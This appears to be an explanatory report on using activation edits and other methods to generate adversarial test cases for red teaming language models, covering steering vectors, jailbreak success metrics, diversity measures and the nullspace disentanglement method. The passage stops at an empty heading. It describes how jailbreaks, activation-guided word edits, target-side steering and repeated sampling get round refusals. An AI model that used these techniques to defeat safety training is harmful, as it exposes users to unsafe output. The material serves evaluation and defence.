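# Editing a language model's hidden states to generate adversarial test cases: effects on attack success, fluency and diversity

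## Background: test cases, hidden states and three ways to use them

Red teaming a language model means deliberately trying to make it produce harmful output so that its developers can measure and fix the failures. A test case is a prompt written to find out whether a model will respond unsafely. Both people and other language models write test cases. Some recent methods also change a language model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while it runs, to get test cases that succeed more often or differ more from the ones a team already has. Such a change, called an activation edit, does not alter the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training.

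The writer model generates test cases for the target model, whose safety is being tested. A judge (a classifier, another language model or a person) decides whether the target model's replies are unsafe.

### Why developers collect test cases, and who writes them

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) note in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that test cases serve both evaluation and training. In an evaluation, a team sends the target a large set of cases and measures the attack success rate, the share of replies that are unsafe. A low rate is reassuring only about prompts like those in the set. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) describe a failure to elicit harmful behaviour as evidence of low risk on the distribution of cases tried. A developer therefore learns little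 more from a thousand near-copies than from one case.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) clearly shows how test cases feed into training. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, hired 324 crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with an assistant and try to make it behave badly. At each turn, the workers saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. The team used these choices to train a preference model, which gives lower scores to more harmful replies, and used its scores to build safer assistants. One kind generated sixteen replies and kept the two least harmful. Another was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model towards replies with high scores. The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, while plain models and models with only a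 safety prompt showed no such trend. The models that picked from sixteen replies were the hardest to attack at every size, though the team noted that they tended to resist by being evasive.

Human writers are slow and expensive. Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. They collected 38,961 attacks, but roughly 80% came from about 50 people, so even a large collection can reflect the ideas of a small group. *Nullspace Disentanglement for Red Teaming Language Models* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that exposure to such material causes psychological harm. Ganguli and colleagues found that their workers mostly enjoyed the task, after being warned in advance and allowed to choose topics within their own tolerance. The two findings are compatible, but the second depends on precautions that not every employer will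 take.

Perez and colleagues, at DeepMind and New York University, replaced the human writer with a language model. In their loop, this model generates test cases, the target model answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. They asked for test cases in well-formed natural language, because garbled strings reveal little about the failures that real users will meet. They targeted a chatbot with 280 billion parameters and tried several ways of generating questions.

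The simplest method was to prompt the writer with the opening of a list of questions and sample half a million continuations. Of these, 3.7% drew an offensive reply, giving 18,444 failures. Few-shot prompting, which adds a handful of earlier questions to the prompt and favors those that had worked, raised the success rate at similar diversity. Reinforcement learning raised it much further. This method rewards the writer when the classifier labels the target's reply offensive, and penalizes it for writing too differently from how it did before this training. With the weakest penalty tested, the writer drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible" because it mostly repeated one kind of successful question, about what the target would do if it were invisible.

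With a stronger penalty, this collapse was less severe, and the writer's questions were about as difficult and as diverse as those of paid human adversaries. People and models also seem to find different kinds of test cases. Of the human questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% for the reinforcement-learning writers and as little as 2.3% for plain sampling.

Later authors have nonetheless treated the tension between success and variety as the central problem of automated red teaming. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the same tendency as mode collapse. Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI attribute it to overfitting to the reward, and say that few-shot prompting has the opposite problem, producing varied outputs that seldom succeed. Their remedy uses only text and rewards. They have one model propose many different goals, then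 reward the model that writes the attacks for producing ones unlike its earlier ones. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) borrows exploration strategies from reinforcement learning for the same purpose.

Zhu, Tran Ho Khanh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering* that sampling more randomly is not enough, because models default to a narrow set of likely outputs and random sampling does not reliably produce variety. They instead intervene in the model's hidden states.

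### From tokens to hidden states to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, and Wang and Shu (2024), in *Trojan Activation Attack*, give a compact account of how a transformer proceeds. The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. This vector starts what researchers call the residual stream: a running list of numbers for each token position, which every later layer reads and adds to. A layer has two parts. Attention gathers information from other positions in the text, so that the vector for "bank" can come to reflect the word "river" a little earlier. A small neural network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then processes each position by itself. If x is the vector at some position on entering a layer, then (leaving out some rescaling)

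x → x + attention(x) → the result + MLP(the result).

A hidden state, or activation, is the vector that the model computes for a token at a given layer. In *LatentBreak*, Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025) write the model as a chain of functions, in which each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. For example, the hidden states at layer 10 depend on the prompt and the first ten layers, and they are layer 11's only source of information about the prompt. Changing these vectors before they reach layer 11 changes the information available to the rest of the model.

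After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state h at the final position by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product of each row with h is that token's score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The model draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process on the longer text. A change to the hidden state therefore affects the next token directly and all later tokens through it.

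### The additive edit

The basic activation edit is an addition:

h' = h + αv

Here v is a steering vector, a fixed vector that represents some property of text, and α is the steering strength, which scales v. Addition suits the architecture because each layer also adds its output to the residual stream, so the next layer processes the steering vector much as it would another contribution from the previous layer.

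The effect on the text is plainest when the edit comes right before the final matrix. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, study this case in a simplified model. The scores become W(h + αv), which is the old scores plus α times Wv. Every token whose row points the same way as v gains, and every token whose row points against v loses. For two tokens with rows u and w, the ratio of their probabilities changes by a factor of

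exp(α (u − w)·v),

so a steady increase in strength shifts the odds between the two exponentially.

It remains to find v. The usual recipe is a difference of means. One runs the model on examples that have the property and on examples that lack it, records the hidden states at one layer, and subtracts the second average from the first:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Taimeskhanov and colleagues trace the idea to 2023 work that took the difference between one pair of contrasting prompts, and to a 2024 paper that averaged the differences over many pairs. It is now routine, and *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) calls it the standard mechanism.

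Suppose the property is formality and hidden states have only two dimensions. Two formal sentences give the hidden states (2, 1) and (4, 3), with mean (3, 2). Two casual ones give (−1, 0) and (1, 2), with mean (0, 1). The steering vector is the difference between the means, v = (3, 1). When the model is about to begin a letter, its hidden state is h = (−1, 2). Its vocabulary consists of "Dear", with row (0.5, 0), and "Hey", with row (−0.5, 0). Without an edit, "Dear" scores −0.5 and "Hey" scores 0.5, so the model will probably open with "Hey". Adding v changes the hidden state to (2, 3), so "Dear" scores 1 and "Hey" scores −1, and the model will probably open with "Dear".

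| Steering strength α | Edited hidden state h' | Probability of "Dear" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 2) | 27% |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 2.5) | 62% |
| 1 | (2, 3) | 88% |
| 2 | (5, 4) | 99% |

The second coordinate has moved too, although neither token depends on it. Perhaps it tracks sentence length, and the formal examples happened to be slightly longer than the casual ones. A difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the two sets, intended or not, so pushing towards formality here would also push towards longer sentences.

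The choice of examples therefore matters a good deal. Taimeskhanov and colleagues distinguish two ways of choosing the negative ones. If the property is lower case, the negative examples can be upper-case strings, the direct opposite, or an arbitrary mixture of upper-case and Greek strings. The two choices generally produce different vectors. Formality has an obvious opposite, but it is much less clear what the opposite of a property such as "this prompt will succeed against that model" would look like, apart from a list of prompts that failed.

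The recipe assumes what researchers call the linear representation hypothesis, that models encode high-level concepts as directions in the space of hidden states. Some evidence for it comes from Wang and Shu, who recorded hidden states for answers that refuse inappropriate requests and for answers that comply, and plotted them in two dimensions. The two kinds were mixed together at one layer but formed separate clusters a few layers later. Such a plot shows that the information is present at that depth, but not that pushing a hidden state from one cluster to the other will produce the corresponding text. Testing that requires making the edit and reading the output. Similarly, *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* cites a result that interpretability is only a weak proxy for usefulness in steering.

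Unlike in the two-dimensional picture, hidden states in real models have thousands of dimensions. The edit also usually comes in the middle of the network, so the remaining layers transform it before it reaches the scores. For these reasons, the formula for the odds is at best a rough guide. An edit that is too strong can make the text incoherent. Some edits do not add a fixed vector. A nullspace projection removes the part of a hidden state that a linear classifier relies on. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the hidden state as a list of mostly inactive features, which lets one raise a few of them and translate the result back.

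### White-box and black-box access

Everything so far assumes access to the model's hidden states. With white-box access, one can read a model's weights, gradients and hidden states, and change them while it runs. Anyone has this access to a model with openly published weights, and developers have it to their own models. With black-box access, one can only send text and read the text that comes back. Customers of commercial models usually have only black-box access, and Perez and colleagues assumed no more than that for their target.

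The labels "white-box" and "black-box" describe a method's access to a particular model, and a red-teaming method often involves more than one model. In *STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) allow the attacker full white-box access to models on the attacker's own machine, but only queries and replies for the target. When they call the method black-box, they mean for the target.

Other papers use the term "black-box" less carefully. *Layer-Wise Perturbations via Sparse Autoencoders for Adversarial Text Generation* (Shu, Kosuga and colleagues, 2025) also describes its attack as black-box, but its procedure intercepts and replaces the output of a layer inside the open model Llama-2-7b-chat. The term can be right only for some other model that receives the finished prompts. When a paper calls its method black-box, it helps to check which model the term applies to.

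### Three arrangements

Methods for producing test cases can use hidden states at different stages, and the stage determines what access a method needs and what it produces.

| Arrangement | Role of the hidden states | Access to the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the writer model | The method changes the writer's hidden states | Black-box is enough | A prompt |
| Searching over wordings | The target's hidden states rank candidate wordings; nothing changes them | White-box during the search | A prompt |
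| Editing the target model | The method changes the target's hidden states | White-box throughout | An altered model and its replies |

Editing the writer requires white-box access only to the writer, which can be a small open model. Han and colleagues use a version of T5, an older model that encodes a text into vectors and decodes them into a new text, and they edit the vectors before decoding. Liu and colleagues add steering vectors to a model with four billion parameters while it describes a strategy, and another model turns the strategy into a prompt. Both methods produce ordinary text that a tester can send to any model, including commercial ones.

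A writer's hidden states carry no direct information about how another model will react, so that information has to come from elsewhere. Han and colleagues take it from the conversations that Ganguli's crowdworkers produced and the workers' ratings of their own success. Liu and colleagues train the model that writes the final prompts on a target's replies. A "black-box" method can therefore still involve the target, and it may need a great many queries before it writes its first useful prompt.

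Searching over wordings uses information from the target itself. Mura and colleagues start from a request that the target refuses and try replacing single words. They keep a replacement if it brings the target's hidden state closer to the average for harmless requests and a judge finds the meaning unchanged. *Activation-Guided Local Editing for Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) belongs to the same family. This approach measures the hidden states but edits only the words. The result is again a prompt, and any success it has is on the unmodified target. The prompt can also be sent to other models, but the search fitted it to one model's hidden states, so its success on others has to be tested separately.

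Editing the target model's hidden states removes the need to search for a prompt. Wang and Shu add a steering vector to an open chat model while it answers, without changing the user's prompt. They are concerned that someone could publish such a model, or offer it as a service, to people who do not know about the vector. Others have used the same approach for exploration. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* describes vectors learned without labelled examples to bring out behaviours that a model does not ordinarily show.

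The vector can also come from someone other than an attacker. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering a target can raise the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training) by up to 57% or lower it by up to 50%, depending on the behaviour the vector promotes. The proposed explanation is that these vectors overlap with the part of the hidden-state space that governs refusal.

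A developer already has white-box access to the target, so the access requirements hardly matter, and the choice depends on what each result is evidence of. A prompt that succeeds against the unmodified target reveals a failure that a user could encounter. An unsafe reply from an edited target shows that the weights can produce such a reply from that hidden state, but not whether any typed prompt would produce that state.

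## How attack success, fluency and diversity are measured

### Attack success rate

An attack success rate is a fraction, and researchers do not all count the same thing in it. When a writer model invents test cases freely, as in the work of Perez and colleagues, the denominator is the number of test cases. Most jailbreak studies start instead from a fixed list of harmful requests, and their denominator is the number of requests, however many attempts the attacker makes at each. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the second kind as

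ASR = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for some attempt t ≤ K]

Here qᵢ is one of n requests, yᵢₜ is the target's reply on attempt t, K is the maximum number of attempts, and J is the judge's verdict, which is 1 if the reply is unsafe. A request counts as a success if any reply within the K attempts is unsafe.

The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight jailbreaks on 50 requests against three small open models and scored the replies with keyword matching, a fine-tuned classifier and a language model following stricter written criteria. Keyword matching counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Translating the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time according to keyword matching, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to the language model. Much of the gap comes from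 replies that neither refuse nor help an attacker. Of the 50 final replies the team reviewed from one target, 31 only translated the request back into English. The classifier was stricter than the language model on a jailbreak that wraps the request in layers of science fiction, with success rates of 0% and 37.3% respectively. The study is small and the team claims no statistical significance, but the 93-point gap between keyword matching and the language model on translated requests is unlikely to be noise.

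Even a fairly accurate judge can make two equally safe models look different. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show this with a short formula. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of unsafe replies that the judge catches, and FPR the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. Then, with one reply per request,

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

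Suppose two models each give unsafe replies 50% of the time, and a judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. For the first model, the judge flags 90% of the unsafe replies and 30% of the safe ones, so the measured rate is 60%. For the second, it flags 76% of the unsafe replies and 16% of the safe ones, so the measured rate is 46%. Judge errors can also distort comparisons between two attacks on one model. Attacks that use nonsense strings may produce more confused replies, which judges sometimes mistake for harmful ones.

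### The StrongREJECT score

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, set out to measure how useful a reply would be to someone with harmful aims. A language model reads the original request and the reply, decides whether the reply is a refusal (r = 1 if so, 0 if not), and rates from 1 to 5 how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is. After rescaling the ratings, the score is

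score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8.

A reply scores 0 if it is a refusal, or if it isn't one but gets the lowest rating on both scales. A reply rated 3 on both scales scores 0.5, and one rated 5 on both scores 1. A yes-or-no count could record both of these last two replies simply as successes.

Because StrongREJECT gives partial scores, an average score is not an ASR, although both run from 0 to 1. An average of 0.5 might mean perfect answers to half the requests or mediocre answers to all of them. Calculating an ASR from the scores requires a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues required more than 0.5, so a reply rated 3 and 3 fails, while one rated 4 and 3 scores 0.625 and passes.

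To test the StrongREJECT score, Souly and colleagues collected 1,361 replies to jailbreak prompts and had five people rate how harmful each one was. On a scale from 0 to 1, matching refusal phrases overestimated harm by 0.484 on average, and StrongREJECT by 0.012. HarmBench, a yes-or-no classifier, was off by 0.013, so a judge can be accurate on average without giving graded scores. Refusal matching also did poorly at ranking jailbreaks by effectiveness. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.394 with the human ranking, compared with 0.846 for StrongREJECT.

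One reason for the discrepancy is that jailbreaks often make the reply worse. The team applied 37 of them to a model without safety training, which would answer harmful requests anyway. The jailbreaks that most reduced refusals in ordinary models tended to make this model's answers worse. Editing a target model's hidden states may also make its answers worse, since the edit interferes directly with the computation that produces them.

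The agreement with human raters may not hold when another team uses the same instructions with a different judge model. Nguyen and colleagues did this, and they note that nobody has validated their version.

### Attempts and selection

If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 and 98% for 392. The number 392 comes from a comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticize. An earlier paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but its method could pick the best of 392 replies to each request, while the rival got only one.

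Repeated sampling is a strong attack by itself. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 once each, none succeeded under any of their three judges. When they sampled 100 replies to each, the success rate rose to 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the StrongREJECT criteria. One team member's informal reading put it at about 42%. Chouldechova and colleagues reached 83% against a Llama 2 model with 50 samples per request, close to the 88% that another study reported for its best jailbreak under a different judge. Part of that 83% is due to the requests, many of which asked for things that no usage policy seems to forbid. Still, a paper that reports the best of K attempts should probably also report what K attempts at the unedited prompt achieve.

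Selecting from many replies also makes a false positive more likely. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of safe replies will flag at least one of 50 independent safe replies 64% of the time. Attackers can select among methods as well as replies. In Souly and colleagues' tests against GPT-4o, the best single jailbreak had an average score of 0.74, but picking the best of 37 jailbreaks for each request raised the average to 0.95.

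### Perplexity as a measure of fluency

Perplexity measures how well a reference language model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the mean negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the reference model assigns to token i given the tokens before it. For example, if four tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their negative logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. The mean is 1.04, and e to the power 1.04 is about 2.83. On average, the model's uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among 2.83 equally likely tokens.

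Low perplexity means that a text is predictable, not necessarily that it is well written. A stock phrase such as "thank you for your help" has low perplexity because each word is easy to guess from the ones before. Repetition can lower perplexity further. If the four tokens above keep repeating, the model soon predicts them with high probability. If it gives each of the next sixteen tokens a probability of 0.95, the perplexity of the whole text falls to about 1.28, even though the repetition doesn't improve the text.

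Odd but readable text can have high perplexity. If the fourth token is an unusual surname with a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.25, the perplexity of the four tokens rises from 2.83 to 20. Jokes, dialect and technical terms, which all appear in real prompts, can have the same effect. Perplexity can also stay low when a text becomes incoherent.

Perplexity values from different reference models are not comparable, partly because models divide text into tokens differently. The four tokens above have a joint probability of 1/64. If a second model gave the same text the same probability but divided it into two tokens, the perplexity would be 8. Training data also matters, since a model trained on internet forums will assign slang a higher probability than one trained on encyclopedias.

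Including a fluency measure in a writer model's training can also affect which attacks it finds. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) trained writer models on the scores of a toxicity classifier, which gave gibberish moderate scores of around 0.2 to 0.3. With no fluency requirement, the models converged on gibberish and found no successful attacks. The team then tried rejecting prompts whose total log-probability was too low, which worked much better but penalized long prompts and rare words such as names. Using only the seven least likely tokens in each prompt worked better still. With one version of their training method, this change raised the number of distinct successful attacks from 78 to 108.

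### Comparing texts

BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference text. For each length n from one to four words, it takes pₙ, the share of the new text's sequences that also occur in the reference, without crediting a sequence more often than the reference contains it. It then combines the four shares:

BLEU = B × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

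B is a penalty for texts shorter than the reference and equals 1 otherwise. If the reference is "please describe how the old lock works", changing "lock" to "clock" gives shares of 6/7, 4/6, 3/5 and 2/4, and a BLEU of 0.64. The paraphrase "explain the mechanism of an antique lock" shares no two-word sequence with the reference, so its BLEU is 0. The prompt about a different object therefore scores far higher than the paraphrase.

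BERTScore is meant to recognize paraphrases. It runs both texts through a language model such as BERT and compares the resulting vectors, which are hidden states like those in the previous section. For each token in the new text, it finds the most similar token in the reference by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average of these similarities is the precision P. Matching in the other direction gives the recall R, and the usual summary is

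F = 2PR / (P + R).

"Antique" can now match "old", but texts on the same topic can also score high when the requests in them differ, such as how to pick a lock and how to stop someone from picking it. Raw scores also tend to cluster near the top of the scale, so a score of 0.85 indicates less similarity than it might seem to.

Self-BLEU computes a BLEU score for each prompt in a set, using all the others as references, then averages the scores. Lower values mean more varied wording. Larger sets give each prompt more chances of a match, so comparisons should use sets of the same size.

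Mean pairwise embedding distance tries to capture variety in meaning. An encoder turns each of m prompts into a single vector eᵢ, and the measure averages the distance over every pair:

D = 2 / (m(m − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)), summed over pairs with i < j.

Researchers can measure diversity by grouping similar prompts into clusters and counting the clusters. A simple greedy algorithm goes through the list and starts a new cluster whenever a prompt is not similar enough to any existing cluster. The count depends on the similarity threshold, the encoder and the clustering algorithm. It also tends to grow with the number of prompts, so when researchers cluster only the successful ones, a method with more successes tends to get a higher count.

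### Three questions about a rewritten prompt

Papers on methods that rewrite existing prompts often use "diversity" for more than one of these comparisons, and sometimes treat a high score on one as evidence about another.

| Question | What one compares | Usual measures |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new prompt differ from its source? | Each new prompt with its source | BLEU, BERTScore |
| Do the new prompts differ from each other? | The new prompts among themselves | Self-BLEU, embedding distance, cluster counts |
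| Does the new prompt keep the source's intent? | What each prompt asks for | A person or language model reads both |

Suppose a method adds the same long pirate story to the start of a hundred different requests. Each new prompt differs a lot from its source, but they all use the same trick. If a method instead turned the requests into questions about a hundred different hobbies, the prompts would differ from both their sources and one another, but they would no longer test what the team wanted.

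When a set of prompts covers many requests, much of the embedding distance between prompts comes from differences in the requests' topics, which the method does not control. One way to avoid this is to compare only prompts written for the same request.

Intent preservation has no standard score. BLEU and BERTScore against the source are at best rough substitutes, as the lock examples suggest. Intent preservation also affects the ASR. In Chouldechova and colleagues' definition, the judge assesses the reply against the original request, so a prompt that has drifted to a harmless topic should fail. If the judge is given only the rewritten prompt, or only the reply, a prompt that has drifted to an easier harmful topic can count as a success.

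*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4.1 during training to rate each prompt for faithfulness to the original objective, use of the intended strategy and coherence. The reward multiplies these ratings, so a prompt that does very badly on one gets a low reward even if it does well on the others. The reward has not been tested as a measure of intent, and GPT-4.1 was also the target in the runs that trained only the attacker.

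### What training for success does to diversity

Some earlier methods reward the model that writes the attacks for novelty. Rainbow Teaming (2024) instead fills a grid of predefined topics and styles with attacks. More recent experiments measure the loss of variety.

Kwon and colleagues trained a writer model with 1.5 billion parameters against a target of the same size. Each method produced 1,024 prompts, and a prompt succeeded if the average toxicity score of five sampled replies from the target exceeded 0.5. The team counted distinct attacks by greedy clustering of the successful prompts. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that maximizes the reward, had a 91.7% success rate and found three distinct attacks.

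Their alternative builds on generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which train a model to produce each prompt y with a probability π(y) proportional to its reward R(y). A prompt with half the reward of the best one should then appear half as often, instead of disappearing. The usual training method has to estimate the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts, and a poor estimate makes training unstable. Stable-GFlowNet compares two prompts at a time and aims for

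π(y₁) / π(y₂) = R(y₁) / R(y₂),

in which the sum cancels. It also ignores pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, because noise in the scores could easily reverse their order.

| Method | ASR | Distinct attacks | Embedding distance | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 | not reported | not reported |
| PPO with a curiosity reward | 36.8% | 4 | not reported | not reported |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
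| Ordinary GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Which method is the most diverse depends on the measure. Jailbreak-R1, a larger writer model that the team used without retraining, has the most varied prompts by embedding distance and Self-BLEU, but few of them work. In one run, its 79 successes formed 78 clusters, while Stable-GFlowNet's 976 formed 107. A count of distinct successes from a fixed number of tries therefore depends on the success rate as well as variety. HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups and can leave out isolated points, found 8 clusters in the same Jailbreak-R1 set and 81 in the Stable-GFlowNet set.

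Kwon and colleagues provide better evidence that the extra variety is useful. They trained copies of the target model to refuse each method's attacks, then attacked each copy with the other methods. The copy trained on the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks still failed on 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's, while the copy trained on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks failed on only 0.03% of the ordinary GFlowNet's. This result does not depend on a clustering threshold, but the target model was very small.

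In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tracked the loss of diversity during training. In three runs, a writer model with 14 billion parameters was rewarded only for successful attacks, while its target was also trained to resist them. At regular intervals, the writer produced eight attacks for each of 26 requests. Tava measured the mean embedding distance between attacks on the same request and divided it by the mean distance for the writer before this training.

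By the final checks, the three writers kept 63%, 61% and 63% of their original spread. Their first-attempt success against the original, untrained target had risen from between 0% and 4% to 85%, 58% and 77%. Spread did not fall immediately, and in two of the runs it rose at first. According to automatic labels, the share of successful attacks that used hypothetical or fictional framings rose from 14% in the first three rounds of attack generation to 63% in the last three.

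Part of the measured decline may come from length, because the attacks grew longer during training and longer attacks tend to lie closer together in the embedding space even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the writers kept 71%, 68% and 72%, a smaller loss. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing interim results, and ran no comparison without the joint training. The runs therefore show that success and narrowing occurred together under this procedure, but they don't show which part of it was responsible.

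Tava was trying to reproduce a finding by Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose writer models reached success rates of about 90% against GPT-4.1 but settled on a narrow set of framings. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect this is why targets trained against such writers remained vulnerable to other styles of jailbreak. They also tried two remedies that keep the model's choice of tokens more random. One increased diversity slightly but was hard to tune. The other kept token choices random but did not change the dominant strategy. They conclude that restoring real variety probably requires a signal about strategies rather than tokens.

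## Removing and restoring "success information": nullspace disentanglement (NDR)

Red teams usually have a stock of old prompts, some of which worked better than others. Han and colleagues look in a model's hidden states for what the better ones have in common. They suppose that every test case contains "success information", which leads a target to respond unsafely, and "semantic information", which is everything else. Their method, nullspace disentanglement for red teaming (NDR), uses a linear classifier to separate the two. It trains a writer model to rebuild prompts without the success information, then writes new prompts from hidden states in which that information is unusually strong.

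### The nullspace of a classifier

A linear classifier multiplies a hidden state x by a matrix W, which has one row for each class, and picks the class with the highest score. The nullspace of W is the set of vectors that W turns into zeros:

N(W) = {v : Wv = 0}

Each of these vectors is at right angles to every row of W. Adding one of them, v, to the hidden state x changes x but none of the scores, since W(x + v) = Wx. The linear combinations of W's rows form the row space. Every hidden state is the sum of a row-space part and a nullspace part, and only the row-space part affects the classifier's choice.

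To find the nullspace part, one takes perpendicular vectors of length 1 that together span the nullspace and makes them the columns of a matrix B. The projection is then

P = BBᵀ,

and W(Px) = 0 for every x. Suppose W = [1, 0, 0], so that the classifier reads only the first of three coordinates. The nullspace contains every vector whose first coordinate is 0. B has the columns (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and P sets the first coordinate to 0 and keeps the other two. It turns (2, 1, 3) into (0, 1, 3).

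*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) used this projection to remove information that a model should ignore, such as gender. Its method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the property, projects every vector onto the classifier's nullspace, and trains a new classifier on the projected vectors. It repeats these steps until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common label. One round is rarely enough, because many directions can carry the same information. In the example above, if the second coordinate also tracked the property, a new classifier could use that coordinate instead.

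In one test, a linear classifier could perfectly distinguish the vectors of male-associated and female-associated words before INLP, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, because INLP removes only the information a linear classifier can use. Ravfogel and colleagues suggested that INLP might also help disentangle different kinds of information in hidden states, and Han and colleagues use the idea this way. However, NDR has only one classifier and does not repeat the search for further directions.

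### Training the decoder

The training data come from conversations in which Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers attacked an assistant. Each prompt is the first message of a conversation, and its label is the worker's rating of the whole conversation, from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Han and colleagues dropped conversations that were rated 0 or did not open with a malicious message, leaving 16,512 prompts for training, 2,064 for validation and 2,065 for testing. About 41% of the training prompts have the top rating.

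The writer model is T5-base, which consists of an encoder and a decoder. Training goes through the same steps for each prompt:

1. NDR deletes some of the words at random. In a prompt of l words, it deletes word i with probability 1 − i/l. An eight-word prompt loses its first word seven times out of eight and never loses its last. On average, a prompt loses almost half its words.
2. The encoder turns the remaining words into vectors, written OE. The encoder's own weights stay frozen throughout.
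3. The classifier W pools these vectors and predicts the rating. Its error is the classification loss, LC.
4. NDR works out P from the current W and projects the vector of each token, which gives Oh = P·OE.
5. The decoder receives only Oh and tries to write the complete original prompt. Its error is the generation loss, LG.

Training adjusts W and the decoder to reduce LG + 5LC. The extra weight on LC makes W converge faster. The projection P depends on W, so a poor W early in training gives a poor P.

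Oh no longer contains anything that W can use to predict success, but the text the decoder must produce did succeed to some degree. Han and colleagues therefore expect the decoder to learn to supply the missing success information itself.

The ratings are only a rough guide to what a prompt does. Many conversations had several turns, so a later message may have earned the rating. The rating also depended on which assistant the worker was given. When three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the conversations, Ganguli and colleagues found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.32 among the reviewers and the original worker, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Kappa rose to 0.49 when the ratings were only split into those of at least 3 and those below 3. Han and colleagues also left out every conversation rated 0, so W is trained to distinguish degrees of success without seeing the clearest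 failures.

### Writing a new prompt

To write a new prompt, NDR encodes an existing one and recovers the part that the projection would have removed:

Ov = OE − Oh

The decoder then receives

Ov + µOE,

where µ is a number between 0 and 1. Since OE is the sum of Ov and Oh, this is the same as

(1 + µ)Ov + µOh.

The edit therefore always strengthens Ov relative to Oh. With µ = 0.2, the setting in the main experiments, Ov has six times the weight of Oh. Even with µ = 1, it has twice the weight, so no setting restores the original hidden states.

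If the classifier is W = [1, 0, 0] and a token has OE = (2, 1, 3), then OE splits into Ov = (2, 0, 0) and Oh = (0, 1, 3). With µ = 0.2, the decoder receives (2, 0, 0) + 0.2 × (2, 1, 3) = (2.4, 0.2, 0.6).

| Input to the decoder | Weight of Ov | Weight of Oh | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited hidden state | 1 | 1 | (2, 1, 3) |
| Training | 0 | 1 | (0, 1, 3) |
| Writing, µ = 0 | 1 | 0 | (2, 0, 0) |
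| Writing, µ = 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | (2.4, 0.2, 0.6) |
| Writing, µ = 1 | 2 | 1 | (4, 1, 3) |

Han and colleagues expect the two effects to add up, since the decoder has learned to supply success information and Ov gives it more. But the decoder never received Ov in training, so how it turns that component into text depends largely on what T5 had learned before. The formula therefore does not guarantee that the approach will work, though it may.

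### How often the prompts succeed

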